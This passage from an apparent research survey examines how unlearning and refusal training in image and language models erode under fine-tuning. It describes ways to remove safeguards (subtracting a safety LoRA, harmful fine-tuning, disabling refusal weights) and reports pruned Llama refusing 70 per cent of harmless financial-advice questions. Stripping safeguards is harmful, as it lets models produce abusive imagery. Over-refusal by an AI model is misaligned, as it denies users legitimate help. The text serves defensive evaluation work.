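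Harmful content in general was harder to suppress. The share of images that Q16 flagged rose from 41.4 per cent to 42.6 after fine-tuning on Pokémon and to 52.3 after Danbooru, where 74 per cent of unlearning's safety gain remained. Adding two separately trained LoRAs didn't noticeably reduce the quality of personalised images.

The method depends on someone reattaching the safety LoRA. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers can make sure this happens, but a user who downloads the parts can leave the safety LoRA off or even subtract it. In one test by Kim and colleagues, subtracting it produced harmful images from a mildly suggestive prompt. Modular LoRA protects against accidents but offers almost no resistance to an attacker. Kim and colleagues call it an intermediate solution.

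### Measuring the delay before a model relearns

A score after a fixed number of steps shows how far a model has relapsed by then, but says little about how quickly it got there. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a measure that covers the whole course of relearning. They train the unlearned model on the forgotten data $D_f$ and add up its remaining error:

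$$\text{RCD}^K = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\left[\,\Phi(\theta_t, D_f) - \Phi(\theta^*, D_f)\,\right]$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps, $\theta^*$ are the best possible weights for that data, and $\Phi$ is an error such as the loss. A higher total means slower relearning.

If the best possible error is zero, a model whose error falls from 1 to 0.4, 0.1 and then 0 has a delay of 1.5, and one whose error falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0 has a delay of 2.7. A third model that starts with an error of 2.7 and relearns everything in one step also has a delay of 2.7. When $\Phi$ is a loss with no upper limit, a model that relearns slowly can therefore get the same score as one that merely starts from a very high loss.

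Tran and Woo also derive an upper limit for gradient descent on a convex loss:

$$\text{RCD} \le \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\left[\,L(\theta, D_f) - L(\theta^*, D_f)\,\right]$$

The fraction, called the condition number, is the largest curvature of the loss divided by the smallest. When it is large, gradient descent must take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it makes slow progress in the flattest. But an upper limit doesn't guarantee a minimum delay, and the losses of image models aren't convex.

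Tran and Woo's unlearning method, Influence Eliminating Unlearning, is designed to increase both factors. It raises the loss on the forgotten data while continuing to train on the data the model should keep, and at every step it shrinks the weights slightly and adds random noise. They report that it resists relearning in image classification and image generation.

This measure tests relearning from the forgotten data, so it describes a deliberate attack. To measure accidental relapse, a developer could instead fine-tune on harmless data and track the harmful loss at each step. The result would depend on the data chosen, and the harmful loss might never reach its minimum, so the total could keep growing for as long as the test ran.

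## Experiments with language models: harmful loss and harmful answers

Tracking the harmful loss during fine-tuning is useful only if the loss indicates how harmful the output is. Most of the image studies report only harmfulness scores, but several groups working on language models have plotted the loss alongside the score. Many of their models learned to refuse from examples that pair harmful questions with safe answers, which is not unlearning in the strict sense. The groups test how well that training survives fine-tuning, with or without an extra defence.

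### The loss and the score during fine-tuning

In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama2-7B, an openly released model, to refuse harmful questions. They then fine-tuned it either on harmful answers from BeaverTails or on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Fine-tuning on the harmful answers lowered the harmful training loss considerably and raised the harmful score. Fine-tuning on SST2 slightly raised the harmful training loss and barely affected the score. The harmful testing loss followed the same pattern, so what the model learned from the harmful examples carried over to questions it had never seen.

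*Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on data of which 10 per cent was harmful. It compared a model that had only learned to refuse with two that also had a defence. The three started at different harmful losses, but in all of them the loss fell and the harmfulness score rose. In a longer test, the undefended model's score climbed during fine-tuning and then jumped in the last few hundred steps. A test that stopped before the jump would have greatly underestimated the model's final harmfulness. In image models, harmful output can instead return in the first few steps.

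Wang and colleagues also raised the harmful loss directly, by adding random noise to the weights of a fine-tuned model. The harmful score fell, as expected if the two are linked. But the strongest noise also reduced accuracy on the user's own task almost to zero, so part of the fall in the score may have occurred only because the noise broke the model.

The link is much weaker when comparing two different models. The model with Huang and colleagues' Booster defence started fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than the undefended model, yet it stayed safer. The undefended model's loss fell further, and after 2,000 steps with 10 per cent harmful data it was the lower of the two.

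One likely reason is that the harmful loss averages over every token of an answer, while the first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses. Suppose a harmful answer is 100 tokens long. A model that refuses might give the first token a probability of 0.0001 but predict the other 99 fairly well, with an average loss of 1, so its harmful loss is 1.08. If fine-tuning raises the first probability to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the loss drops only to 0.99, but the model now answers the question. Another model might have so little knowledge of the subject that its loss is 3 on every token. Fine-tuning could lower that to 2 and still leave the model unable to give a usable answer.

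### Making each harmful step less effective

Booster changes the refusal training so that later steps on harmful data lower the harmful loss by less. With $L_A$ for the loss on the refusal examples, it minimises

$$L_A(\theta) + \lambda\left[\,L_H(\theta) - L_H\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_H(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

The second $L_H$ in the bracket is the harmful loss after one simulated training step of length $\alpha$ on harmful data, so the bracket is the drop in harmful loss that an attacker would get from that step. $\lambda$ sets how much the drop counts. For a small step, the bracket is approximately $\alpha\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert$, so Booster favours weights where the harmful loss has a gentle slope. Meta-Unlearning penalises the same slope in image models.

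The bracket measures only how much one step would lower the harmful loss, so it does not reward a high harmful loss. If one step would take one model from 2.0 to 1.6 and another from 1.2 to 1.15, the bracket is 0.4 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Booster therefore favors the second model, although its harmful loss is lower. This may explain why Booster's harmful loss starts so low.

Computing the exact gradient of the bracketed term would require second derivatives. Booster avoids them with the same shortcut that made ResAlign less effective. Each training step still requires three gradients, so the refusal training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54.

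In Huang and colleagues' own tests, with 1,000 SST2 examples, 10 per cent of them replaced by harmful ones, the harmful score was 8.3 per cent with Booster and 33.7 per cent without it. The advantage shrank as the user's dataset grew. With 2,500 examples and the same share of harmful ones, the score was 50.9 per cent with Booster and 75.3 per cent without it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the scores were 36.7 and 40.7 per cent, though that run also made 100 passes through the data instead of 20.

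Booster is also sensitive to its settings. Raising the simulated step length $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the score from 8.3 to 72.4 per cent, which is far worse than using no defence. A developer who wants to use it would have to tune it against realistic fine-tuning runs before releasing the model.

### Removing information from the activations

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that safety training leaves harmful capabilities in place and merely routes around them. Their method, RepNoise, therefore targets the model's activations, the internal vectors that each layer passes to the next, as well as its output. Its loss has three terms:

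$$L_R(\theta) + \alpha N(\theta) - \beta L_H(\theta)$$

Here $L_R$ is the loss on harmless text, and minimizing it preserves the model's ordinary abilities. Subtracting $\beta L_H$ raises the harmful loss, as many unlearning methods do. The new term, $N$, measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random Gaussian noise, and RepNoise reduces this distance layer by layer. If the activations followed the same noise distribution for every harmful text, they would contain no information about the text, and later layers could not use them to predict a harmful answer.

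To test RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues trained models on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. They measured harmfulness as a classifier's average score, from 0 to 1. The score for undefended Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, it reached only 0.08 to 0.13. With a version of RepNoise without the noise term, it ended between 0.26 and 0.77, so raising the harmful loss alone was not enough. This is a strong result, but the attacks used data from the same source as the defence.

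### Later tests of both defences

Huang et al. and Wang et al. each tested RepNoise and Booster on Llama2-7B with different shares of harmful data. Huang et al. used SST2 as the harmless data, and Wang et al. used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the harmful score after fine-tuning, in per cent.

| Harmless data | Defence | No harmful data | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful |
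|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Refusal training only | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 61.7 |
| SST2 | RepNoise | 1.2 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 55.5 |
| SST2 | Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 25.5 |
| GSM8K | Refusal training only | 5.2 | 27.5 | 45.8 | 67.0 |
| GSM8K | RepNoise | 2.7 | 22.2 | 32.0 | 54.0 |
| GSM8K | Booster | 4.6 | 21.0 | 42.3 | 69.3 |
| GSM8K | Panacea | 1.8 | 9.9 | 20.1 | 34.8 |

When the data contained nothing harmful, every model ended at about 5 per cent or less, including those without a defence. Replacing one example in twenty with a harmful one raised the undefended models above 20 per cent. For these two narrow tasks, accidentally including harmful examples is much more dangerous than training on the harmless data.

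RepNoise did far worse in later tests than in its original ones. It helped only slightly on SST2, and on another model, Qwen2-7B, both groups found it worse than refusal training alone. Huang and colleagues also cite two studies in which it failed under particular attacks. The later tests used LoRA and started from plain Llama2-7B, whereas Rosati and colleagues started from a version that its developer had already trained for safety. The later results therefore show that the protection depends heavily on the setting, but they don't refute the original figures.

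Booster also lost most of its advantage when another group tested it. On GSM8K with 10 per cent harmful data, Huang and colleagues measured 6.4 per cent harmful answers with Booster and 14.8 per cent without it, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 42.3 and 45.8 per cent. A likely cause is the learning rate, which Wang and colleagues set twice as high. They also built the defences with fewer harmful examples, 1,000 instead of 5,000, but Huang and colleagues had found that even 50 were enough. The relearning tests on hazardous biology were also sensitive to the learning rate.

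Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, fine-tuned models treated with RepNoise or NPO, another unlearning method, on 500 harmful examples. At first, both models had a higher harmful loss and lower harmful scores than an undefended model. After about 400 steps, their losses had converged to the undefended model's level, and their scores eventually became comparable too. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the models' general ability to learn, which selective unlearning leaves intact.

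Their own defence, CTRAP, is designed to make that ability fail under attack. It trains the model so that a step towards harmful answers also pushes it towards repeating one fixed word, whatever the question. This resembles the self-destruction in Meta-Unlearning. The harmful loss of a CTRAP model stayed high when the fine-tuning data was purely harmless, so the 400-step result applies to a deliberate attack, not to fine-tuning by an ordinary user.

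Yi and colleagues also point out that the usual harmful score can count nonsense as harmful, because the BeaverTails moderation model sometimes treats an answer as safe only if it is an explicit refusal. The later tests may therefore understate how well RepNoise works if it makes a model answer harmful questions with nonsense. Yi and colleagues add a second score that judges the answer without the question, although this loses the context needed to recognise some harmful answers.

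### Repairing the model after fine-tuning

Because defences installed beforehand wore off, Wang and colleagues repair the model afterwards. Their method, Panacea, computes the direction in which the harmful loss rises fastest and adds a step of fixed length $\rho$ in that direction to the fine-tuned weights:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{FT}} + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_H}{\lVert \nabla L_H\rVert}$$

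The fine-tuning includes an extra term that makes this final step more effective. On GSM8K with 10 per cent harmful data, the step reduced the score from 44.3 to 20.1 per cent, while mathematics accuracy rose slightly, from 16.0 to 16.7 per cent. The step therefore produces nearly all of the method's benefit. A directed change is also much less destructive than random noise.

After fine-tuning on purely harmless GSM8K data, Panacea's score was 1.8 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for refusal training alone, but its accuracy was also lower, at 15.0 per cent compared with 16.4 per cent. As with Modular LoRA, someone who has downloaded the weights can omit the repair.

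### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, provide a more direct test of removal. They set a very small number of weights to zero, about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the model, then fine-tuned it on harmless data. For each weight $W_{ij}$, they calculated

$$I_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L_H}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

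Setting a weight to zero changes the harmful loss by approximately $-I_{ij}$. If a weight is 0.5 and its derivative is −0.2, then $I_{ij}$ is −0.1 and removing the weight raises the harmful loss by about 0.1. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights with the most negative $I_{ij}$, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

They fine-tuned pruned and unpruned models for one pass through Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then asked the models harmful questions from five categories and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives 0 for a refusal or a harmless answer and 1 for a fully harmful one. The scores before fine-tuning come from a separate test of translated prompts, using only the questions left untranslated. The last column gives the retained safety gain relative to the unpruned model fine-tuned on the same data.

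| Model | Unpruned, before → after | Pruned, before → after | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 → 0.300 | 0.004 → 0.036 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 → 0.204 | 0.011 → 0.083 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 → 0.224 | 0.013 → 0.153 | 34% |

Pruning helped all three models, but harmfulness still increased in each of them. For Llama, pruning cut the increase from 0.274 to 0.032. Pruning lowered the starting harmfulness of Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model, but didn't make it more resistant to harmless fine-tuning. Its harmfulness increased by 0.140 with pruning and 0.129 without, a difference well within the variation across seeds. This result doesn't support Orgad and colleagues' general statement that pruned models show a significantly smaller increase.

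Fine-tuning on Dolly raised the harmfulness of the unpruned models far more than fine-tuning on SST2 did in Huang and colleagues' tests. Dolly may be closer to the harmful questions, because both call for full answers to open requests. But the Dolly tests also used a learning rate 50 times higher, along with different models and scores, so the comparison can't show how much the content of the data mattered.

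Pruning also made the models more cautious about harmless questions. Llama refused 70.1 per cent of ordinary questions about financial advice after pruning, up from 2.3 per cent. The Qwen models usually still answered, although they often apologised first. General benchmarks showed little damage apart from a drop in following instructions, so they wouldn't have revealed Llama's refusals on financial advice.

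### Lost refusal and regained knowledge

A model that gives a harmful answer after fine-tuning may have stopped refusing, or it may have relearned something it could no longer produce. Orgad and colleagues separated these possibilities by disabling refusal and then testing what the model could still write. In the strongest version of the test, unpruned Llama scored 0.67 and pruned Llama scored 0.35. Pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text where the unpruned ones gave harmful instructions. Pruning had therefore damaged the models' ability to write harmful answers, apart from any effect on refusal.

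The damage was incomplete, however. Pruned Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.46 with refusal disabled, so its score of 0.153 after training on Dolly could come entirely from weaker refusal rather than relearning.

Refusal may also be easier to break by accident. Orgad and colleagues disabled it by removing weights in only five to seven consecutive layers, while the weights behind harmful answers were spread across much more of the network. After the refusal weights were removed, the models could still write harmful answers fluently.

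The pruned models also retained knowledge about harm. When the researchers got past the refusals, pruned Llama could still explain why a request was harmful almost as well as before pruning, with an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6. But it wrongly labelled 32 per cent of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2 per cent.

Training on 30 harmful examples largely restored the ability to give harmful answers. Thirty examples can't contain the knowledge needed for five categories of harm, so most of it must have survived the pruning. Some of the restored answers had the form of instructions but no useful content, and StrongREJECT often scored them nearly as high as real instructions. A second judge rated how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions. It gave the unpruned models a median of 9 out of 10 and the pruned models lower ratings overall.

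In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) test knowledge without involving refusal. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on 80 per cent of them, and ask it multiple-choice questions about the other 20 per cent. The retraining data contains as little information as possible about the tested facts, so correct answers should mainly reflect knowledge that unlearning did not remove.

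They explain relearning by looking at the directions in which a model's activations vary most. Existing unlearning methods mostly change the activations along these dominant directions, and relearning reverses those changes quickly. In a simplified model, the share of the change that relearning reverses in direction $k$ after $T$ steps is

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in that direction and $c$ is a constant. If $cT = 0.3$, relearning reverses 95 per cent of the change in a direction with a variance of 10, but only 3 per cent in one with a variance of 0.1. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore leaves out the dominant directions when it calculates the unlearning loss.

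The table shows the percentage of questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. It scored 57.6 per cent before unlearning. RMU and MLP Breaking are existing methods that disrupt a model's activations. CIR removes dominant directions from the gradients instead of the loss.

| Unlearning method | Before relearning | After relearning | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
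| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 10% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 13% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 55% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 6% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 55% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 82% |

MCU did little on its own, and Xiao and colleagues got the large improvement only by combining it with CIR. The best combination kept 82 per cent of its gain under an attack that used related material. They cite earlier evidence that harmless, unrelated fine-tuning can also undo unlearning, but this test doesn't measure how much it would undo.

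TAR is an adversarial method that, like Booster, simulates harmful training while building the defence. In the hazardous biology tests, TAR delayed relearning but did not prevent it.

### What carries over to image models

Unlearned image models usually don't refuse prompts, but methods such as ESD can have a similar effect by redirecting a risky prompt to a different picture. Fine-tuning can undo this redirection while the model still has the ability to draw the original content. This would explain why fine-tuning on a few dozen pictures without cars made an ESD model draw cars again. As with the 30 harmful examples for the pruned language models, so little data can only have restored access to something the model had already learned.

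The main lesson about the harmful loss probably applies to image models too. The loss is a reasonable way to follow one model through a fine-tuning run, but a high starting loss doesn't prove that a model will stay safe. Defences for image models also need testing at more than one learning rate.

The reassuring result for SST2 does not carry over to image models. Labelling film reviews has little to do with answering harmful questions, whereas fine-tuning an image model on almost any pictures trains the same drawing ability that harmful prompts use. Even fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures brought some nudity back. Fine-tuning a language model on Dolly is the closer parallel, because it trains the model to follow instructions and write full answers, which harmful questions also require.

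## What residual harmfulness means for released and deployed models

In the experiments so far, researchers unlearned a model and then fine-tuned it themselves. But people have shared hundreds of thousands of fine-tuned image models, so a developer who releases an unlearned model should expect users to fine-tune it too.

### What people do with models they can fine-tune

Civitai is a website where people share fine-tuned image models and the pictures they make with them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 231,252 models there in January 2025. Of these, 9,948 were complete models. The rest were adapters such as LoRAs, which need a complete model to work, and about 15 per cent of the adapters imitated a particular real person. The share of images the site rated as adult rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024, though the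 ratings rely partly on classifiers that wrongly flag women more often than men. *Civiverse* (2024) cautions that Civitai may not be typical, since services such as DALL·E restrict explicit content.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in total. Some creators reported using as few as 20 pictures, and according to one tutorial, a LoRA could be finished in 15 minutes. But among 10,991 of the more popular Stable Diffusion variants on Civitai and Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, 3.7 per cent had names that indicated sexual content and 7.3 per cent imitated real people. The first figure is probably too low, because creators can leave a sexual purpose out of the name. Even so, many people seem to fine-tune for harmless reasons, and these users could undo unlearning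 by accident.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for models advertised for uses that the sites prohibit or restrict, such as sexual content, violence and copyright infringement. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately. About 95 per cent were LoRAs, and 76 per cent were for sexual content or nudity. An automatic judge rated the harmfulness of images from 170 of these models and 18 of their base models on a scale from 1 to 5. The specialised models averaged 3.12 and the base models 3.07, so the base models could evidently already produce a good deal of harmful content. The specialised models averaged 3.42 on prompts that matched their purpose, but the higher score may come partly from the narrower choice of prompts.

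None of these studies can show whether unlearning failed, because that requires a model known to have unlearned something, harmless fine-tuning data, and scores from before and after fine-tuning. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons. The models that Wang and colleagues found were built to be harmful. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) reports that popular shared models complied with every kind of harmful prompt tested, but a model that never had safety training would do the same.

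The studies are more useful for judging which experiments are realistic. Among the 22,135 harmful models with a known base, 57 per cent were built on Illustrious or Pony, two descendants of Stable Diffusion XL, and only 22 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.x or 2.x. If people who fine-tune for harmless purposes make similar choices, the most realistic test is to fine-tune a model from the XL family with LoRA. Most published experiments instead used Stable Diffusion v1.4 or v1.5, often with full fine-tuning.

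### What developers disclose

Black Forest Labs does report removing harmful abilities from its FLUX models before release. The model card for *FLUX.2 dev* describes filtering explicit images and known child sexual abuse material out of the training data, then several rounds of targeted fine-tuning. In February 2026, the company added that its post-training measures reduce "vulnerabilities" by 77 to 98 per cent before release, and that outside evaluators found far fewer serious ones in FLUX.2 than in other leading open models (Black Forest Labs, 2026).

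Those percentages describe the model as released. Suppose the measures cut the number of vulnerabilities from 100 to 2, and a user's fine-tuning then destroys half of that gain. The user's version would have 51. The company's figures can't rule this out, and the concern is realistic because harmless fine-tuning brought back signatures that the earlier FLUX.1 [dev] had almost stopped drawing. Outsiders also have little information about FLUX.2, since the European Open Source AI Index lists no research paper, training code or list of data sources for it.

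Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, mentions fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs" in its integrity transparency report. Its staff run tests to guide both before a release. A user's LoRA trained on top of a safety LoRA can learn to cancel it. Whether that applies to Stability AI's models depends on how the company builds the safety LoRAs into the released weights. In its model card, *stable diffusion 3.5 large*, the company says that some harmful content may remain and advises deployers to add their own safeguards.

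Neither company appears to have published harmfulness scores for its models after harmless fine-tuning. They may run such tests privately.

The evidence is firmer for video models. For *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) read the English-language technical reports on ten popular open-weight video models, which anyone can download. None of the ten developers mentioned unlearning, protection against tampering, or testing a model after fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues also wrote to all ten and received one brief reply. The developers may have used safeguards without documenting them, but users have no evidence of safeguards to rely on.

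Two of the ten developers said they filter explicit material out of their training data, and image models offer some evidence of how much that helps. Stability AI filtered adult images out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2.x but not for 1.x. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 adult models based on 1.x and 186 based on 2.x, or about 200 times as many for 1.x. They see this as strong evidence for filtering. However, their ratios of adult to other models imply that 1.x also has about 80 times as many non-adult models, so most of the gap exists because few people fine-tuned 2.x for any purpose. Filtering may partly explain that too, since some users said they abandoned 2.x because it couldn't draw nudity.

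### From a benchmark rate to a number of images

A harmfulness score is a rate on risky prompts. A service also needs to know how many harmful images it will produce, which depends on how often users send such prompts. If $N$ is the number of requests, $q$ the share that are risky and $h$ the harmfulness score as a fraction, the expected number is

$$E = N \times q \times h$$

Suppose a hypothetical service receives one million requests and generates one image for each. If one request in a thousand is risky, the service receives 1,000 risky requests. The scores below are the inappropriate rates that Li and colleagues measured.

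| Model | Score | Expected harmful images |
|---|---|---|
| ResAlign, before fine-tuning | 0.0014 | about 1 |
| ResAlign, after DiffusionDB | 0.0687 | about 69 |
| AdvUnlearn, after DiffusionDB | 0.2975 | about 298 |
| Original Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.3598 | about 360 |

The share of risky requests matters as much as the score, and that share can be far higher than one in a thousand. In 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics put a decoy image editor on Hugging Face that collected requests without producing any pictures. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the decoy received 1,081 requests within a week, and 73 per cent were sexual, although it wasn't labelled as a tool for adult content. If 73 per cent of a million requests were risky, a score of 6.87 per cent would mean about 50,000 harmful images, compared with 69 if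 one in a thousand were risky. This calculation is only illustrative, because people who edit photographs on a free public page aren't typical of all users and nobody measured that score on editing requests.

I2P consists of risky prompts, so its rates don't measure how often a model produces harmful images in ordinary use. The 84 per cent that Suriyakumar and colleagues measured for ESD after fine-tuning, for example, doesn't mean that 84 per cent of a customer's pictures would be harmful. I2P can also make a model look safer than it is, because most of its prompts sound innocent, and a user who openly asks for nudity may get it much more often.

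The formula also leaves out the other 999,000 requests. If one in 10,000 of those produced a harmful image, they would add about 100, more than the 69 that risky requests to ResAlign would produce. Kim and colleagues found that nudity detections rose even on prompts about everyday activities after fine-tuning on Danbooru drawings. A service with mostly harmless traffic therefore also needs a test on ordinary prompts, and that test needs many more images because the rates are so low.

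### The average version and the worst one

Each fine-tuned version of an open model has its own harmfulness score. Suppose users make 1,000 versions of an unlearned model, and 990 of them produce harmful pictures for 2 per cent of risky prompts, while the other ten do so for 30 per cent. The average is only 2.3 per cent, which hides how harmful those ten versions are.

The average also treats every version as equally popular. If the ten bad versions receive half of the risky requests, the rate users experience is 16 per cent. Popularity on sharing sites is very uneven. The most popular of the models that Wang and colleagues found had 19 million downloads, while the average was about 8,800. Accidental relapses won't necessarily happen in popular models, but a developer can't assume they will happen only in obscure ones.

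Developers need to know how harmful a model could plausibly become after fine-tuning. Nobody can test the worst possible version, since some users will train on explicit pictures. Developers can realistically aim to measure how often ordinary, harmless fine-tuning pushes a model over a set limit for harmfulness.

### A release test

The weaknesses in the published experiments suggest what a better test would look like:

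1. Set the highest acceptable harmfulness score before any results are available.
2. Choose harmless datasets that represent what users will train on. Some should have nothing to do with the erased content and others should come close to it. For a model that has unlearned nudity, Alam and colleagues suggest classical sculpture and beach photography.
3. Fine-tune with LoRA and with full training, at several learning rates, and repeat the runs with different random seeds.
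4. Score each version early in the run as well as at the end, because harmful output can peak long before the model has learned the new style. The highest score counts.
5. Use two classifiers that work differently. People who don't know which version made an image should label a random sample, plus the images on which the classifiers disagree.
6. Compare the upper confidence limit of each score with the acceptable limit.

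The expected-output formula can also give the highest acceptable score. If the limit for the hypothetical service is 50 harmful images per million requests, that score is $50/(1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001)$, or 5 per cent. If one request in a hundred were risky, instead of one in a thousand, it would be 0.5 per cent.

Using the upper confidence limit makes a small test harder to pass. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 5 per cent, a version may produce at most 38 harmful images in a test of 1,000, or one in a test of 100. An observed rate of 4.5 per cent in 1,000 images would fail, because the true rate could easily be above 5 per cent. This gives developers a reason to run larger tests. If the rule used only the observed rate, a developer could more easily pass by chance with a small test.

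The test also needs enough fine-tuning runs. If ten runs all stay under the limit, up to 26 per cent of similar runs could still exceed it. With 60 runs and no failures, that figure falls to about 5 per cent. The runs should use data that is as varied as possible, since 60 seeds on one set of Pokémon pictures would be little evidence of what happens with portraits. Testing 60 runs with 1,000 images each takes 60,000 images, not many more than the 47,030 in one full I2P test with ten images per prompt.

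The developer should fine-tune the original model on the same data and run the same test on it to calculate how much of the safety gain remains. The developer should also count broken images, because a model that produces noise for risky prompts would otherwise pass easily.

With an illustrative limit of 5 per cent, AdvUnlearn would pass such a test before fine-tuning, at 1.8 per cent, but fail it afterwards on both of Li and colleagues' datasets. After fine-tuning, ResAlign would pass on DreamBench++ but fail on DiffusionDB. A service with a stricter limit would reject both models.

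### Hosted fine-tuning and open weights

A company can offer fine-tuning as a service without giving customers the weights. Kim and colleagues note that such services usually filter the customer's training data for harmful content. That filter can't prevent fine-tuning from accidentally undoing the unlearning, because the data that causes this is harmless. The change is also easy to overlook. Alam and colleagues describe a provider who adapts a model to a customer's pictures and notices only that the generated images look good.

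But the provider of a hosted service controls everything that happens after training. It can score each new version for harmfulness before the customer uses it, return to an earlier checkpoint if the score is too high, or reattach a safety LoRA. It can also filter prompts and finished images. A filter that catches 90 per cent of harmful images would reduce the 298 in the example above to about 30. Black Forest Labs claims that standard moderation can remove most, if not all, of the remaining vulnerabilities to non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

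A provider should use different classifiers to test the model and to filter its output. If it uses NudeNet for both, any nudity that NudeNet misses will get past both the test and the filter.

Hosting helps only if the provider uses this control. AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face's hosted pages, and seven undressed an AI-generated woman when asked to in plain words. Only 3 per cent of the pages it audited had any moderation of their output. Keeping a model's weights closed doesn't guarantee that it is safe either. Kamachee and colleagues cite reports that people used the image editor of Grok, xAI's closed model, to make up to 7,751 sexualised images per hour around the end of 2025.

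A developer loses control of a model when it releases the weights. It can't test versions it never sees or stop users from removing a filter by changing the code that runs the model. It also can't recall a bad version. Almost 12 per cent of the harmful models that Wang and colleagues counted remained available through an archive site after their original sites had banned them. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

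For open weights, the release test is the developer's last chance to find a relapse, so the limit on residual harmfulness should be stricter than for a hosted service with a filter. Kamachee and colleagues also recommend releasing a model in stages. A developer could first offer it only through a hosted fine-tuning service, watch what customers train on and how the scores change, and repair the model before publishing the weights. The developer would then have real examples of fine-tuning data instead of guesses about what is representative.

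### Who should answer for a relapse

Developers tend to place responsibility on the people who use or fine-tune their models. Stability AI requires users to follow its acceptable use policy when they fine-tune. In the model card for NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, the company makes users responsible for legal compliance and for reviewing their safeguards regularly. This is reasonable when someone intends to make harmful pictures, but less fair to a user who trains on pictures of a dog and has no reason to suspect that this could affect whether the model generates nudity.

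Kamachee and colleagues put more of the responsibility on developers. They argue that a developer who trains on explicit material, adds few safeguards and then publishes the weights contributes to foreseeable harm, even though no safeguard is perfect. They also blame sharing sites that don't look for abusive models. AI Forensics makes a similar complaint about Hugging Face. Paul Bouchaud, the group's lead researcher, says the platform applies no safeguards itself and leaves them to individual developers (*Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*, IBTimes UK).

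Kamachee and colleagues argue that one developer's care still helps when less careful developers keep publishing unsafe models, because added effort deters some people. The case is stronger for accidental relapse, because a user who wants a safe starting point won't switch to an unsafe model just because one exists.

For harmless fine-tuning, a fair division of responsibility would have each side run the tests that only it can run. The developer would test many kinds of fine-tuning before release and warn users which ones are risky, and the deployer would test the final version. If the developer publishes no scores after fine-tuning, deployers have to discover the risks themselves. Deployers who do have those scores have little excuse for not testing their own version.

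### What the law says

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. As a rule of thumb, under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. For scale, Stable Diffusion, which may be too small to count as a general-purpose model, took 150,000 GPU hours to train, so the threshold would be 50,000 hours. A LoRA that takes 15 minutes on one GPU uses 1/200,000 of that.

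So almost nobody who personalises an image model will become a model provider under this rule. The rule is also a poor guide to how much safety is lost, since 20 steps of fine-tuning brought back some of the celebrities that MACE had erased. Someone who builds a product on a fine-tuned model can still have other duties, such as the AI Act's requirement, mentioned by Hawkins and colleagues, to mark synthetic images so that others can identify them as synthetic.

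According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI rules took effect on 27 July and bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The main concern behind the ban on intimate imagery is apps that undress real people without their consent. NudeNet also flags nude pictures of people who don't exist, so a high inappropriate rate wouldn't by itself show that a model breaks the law.

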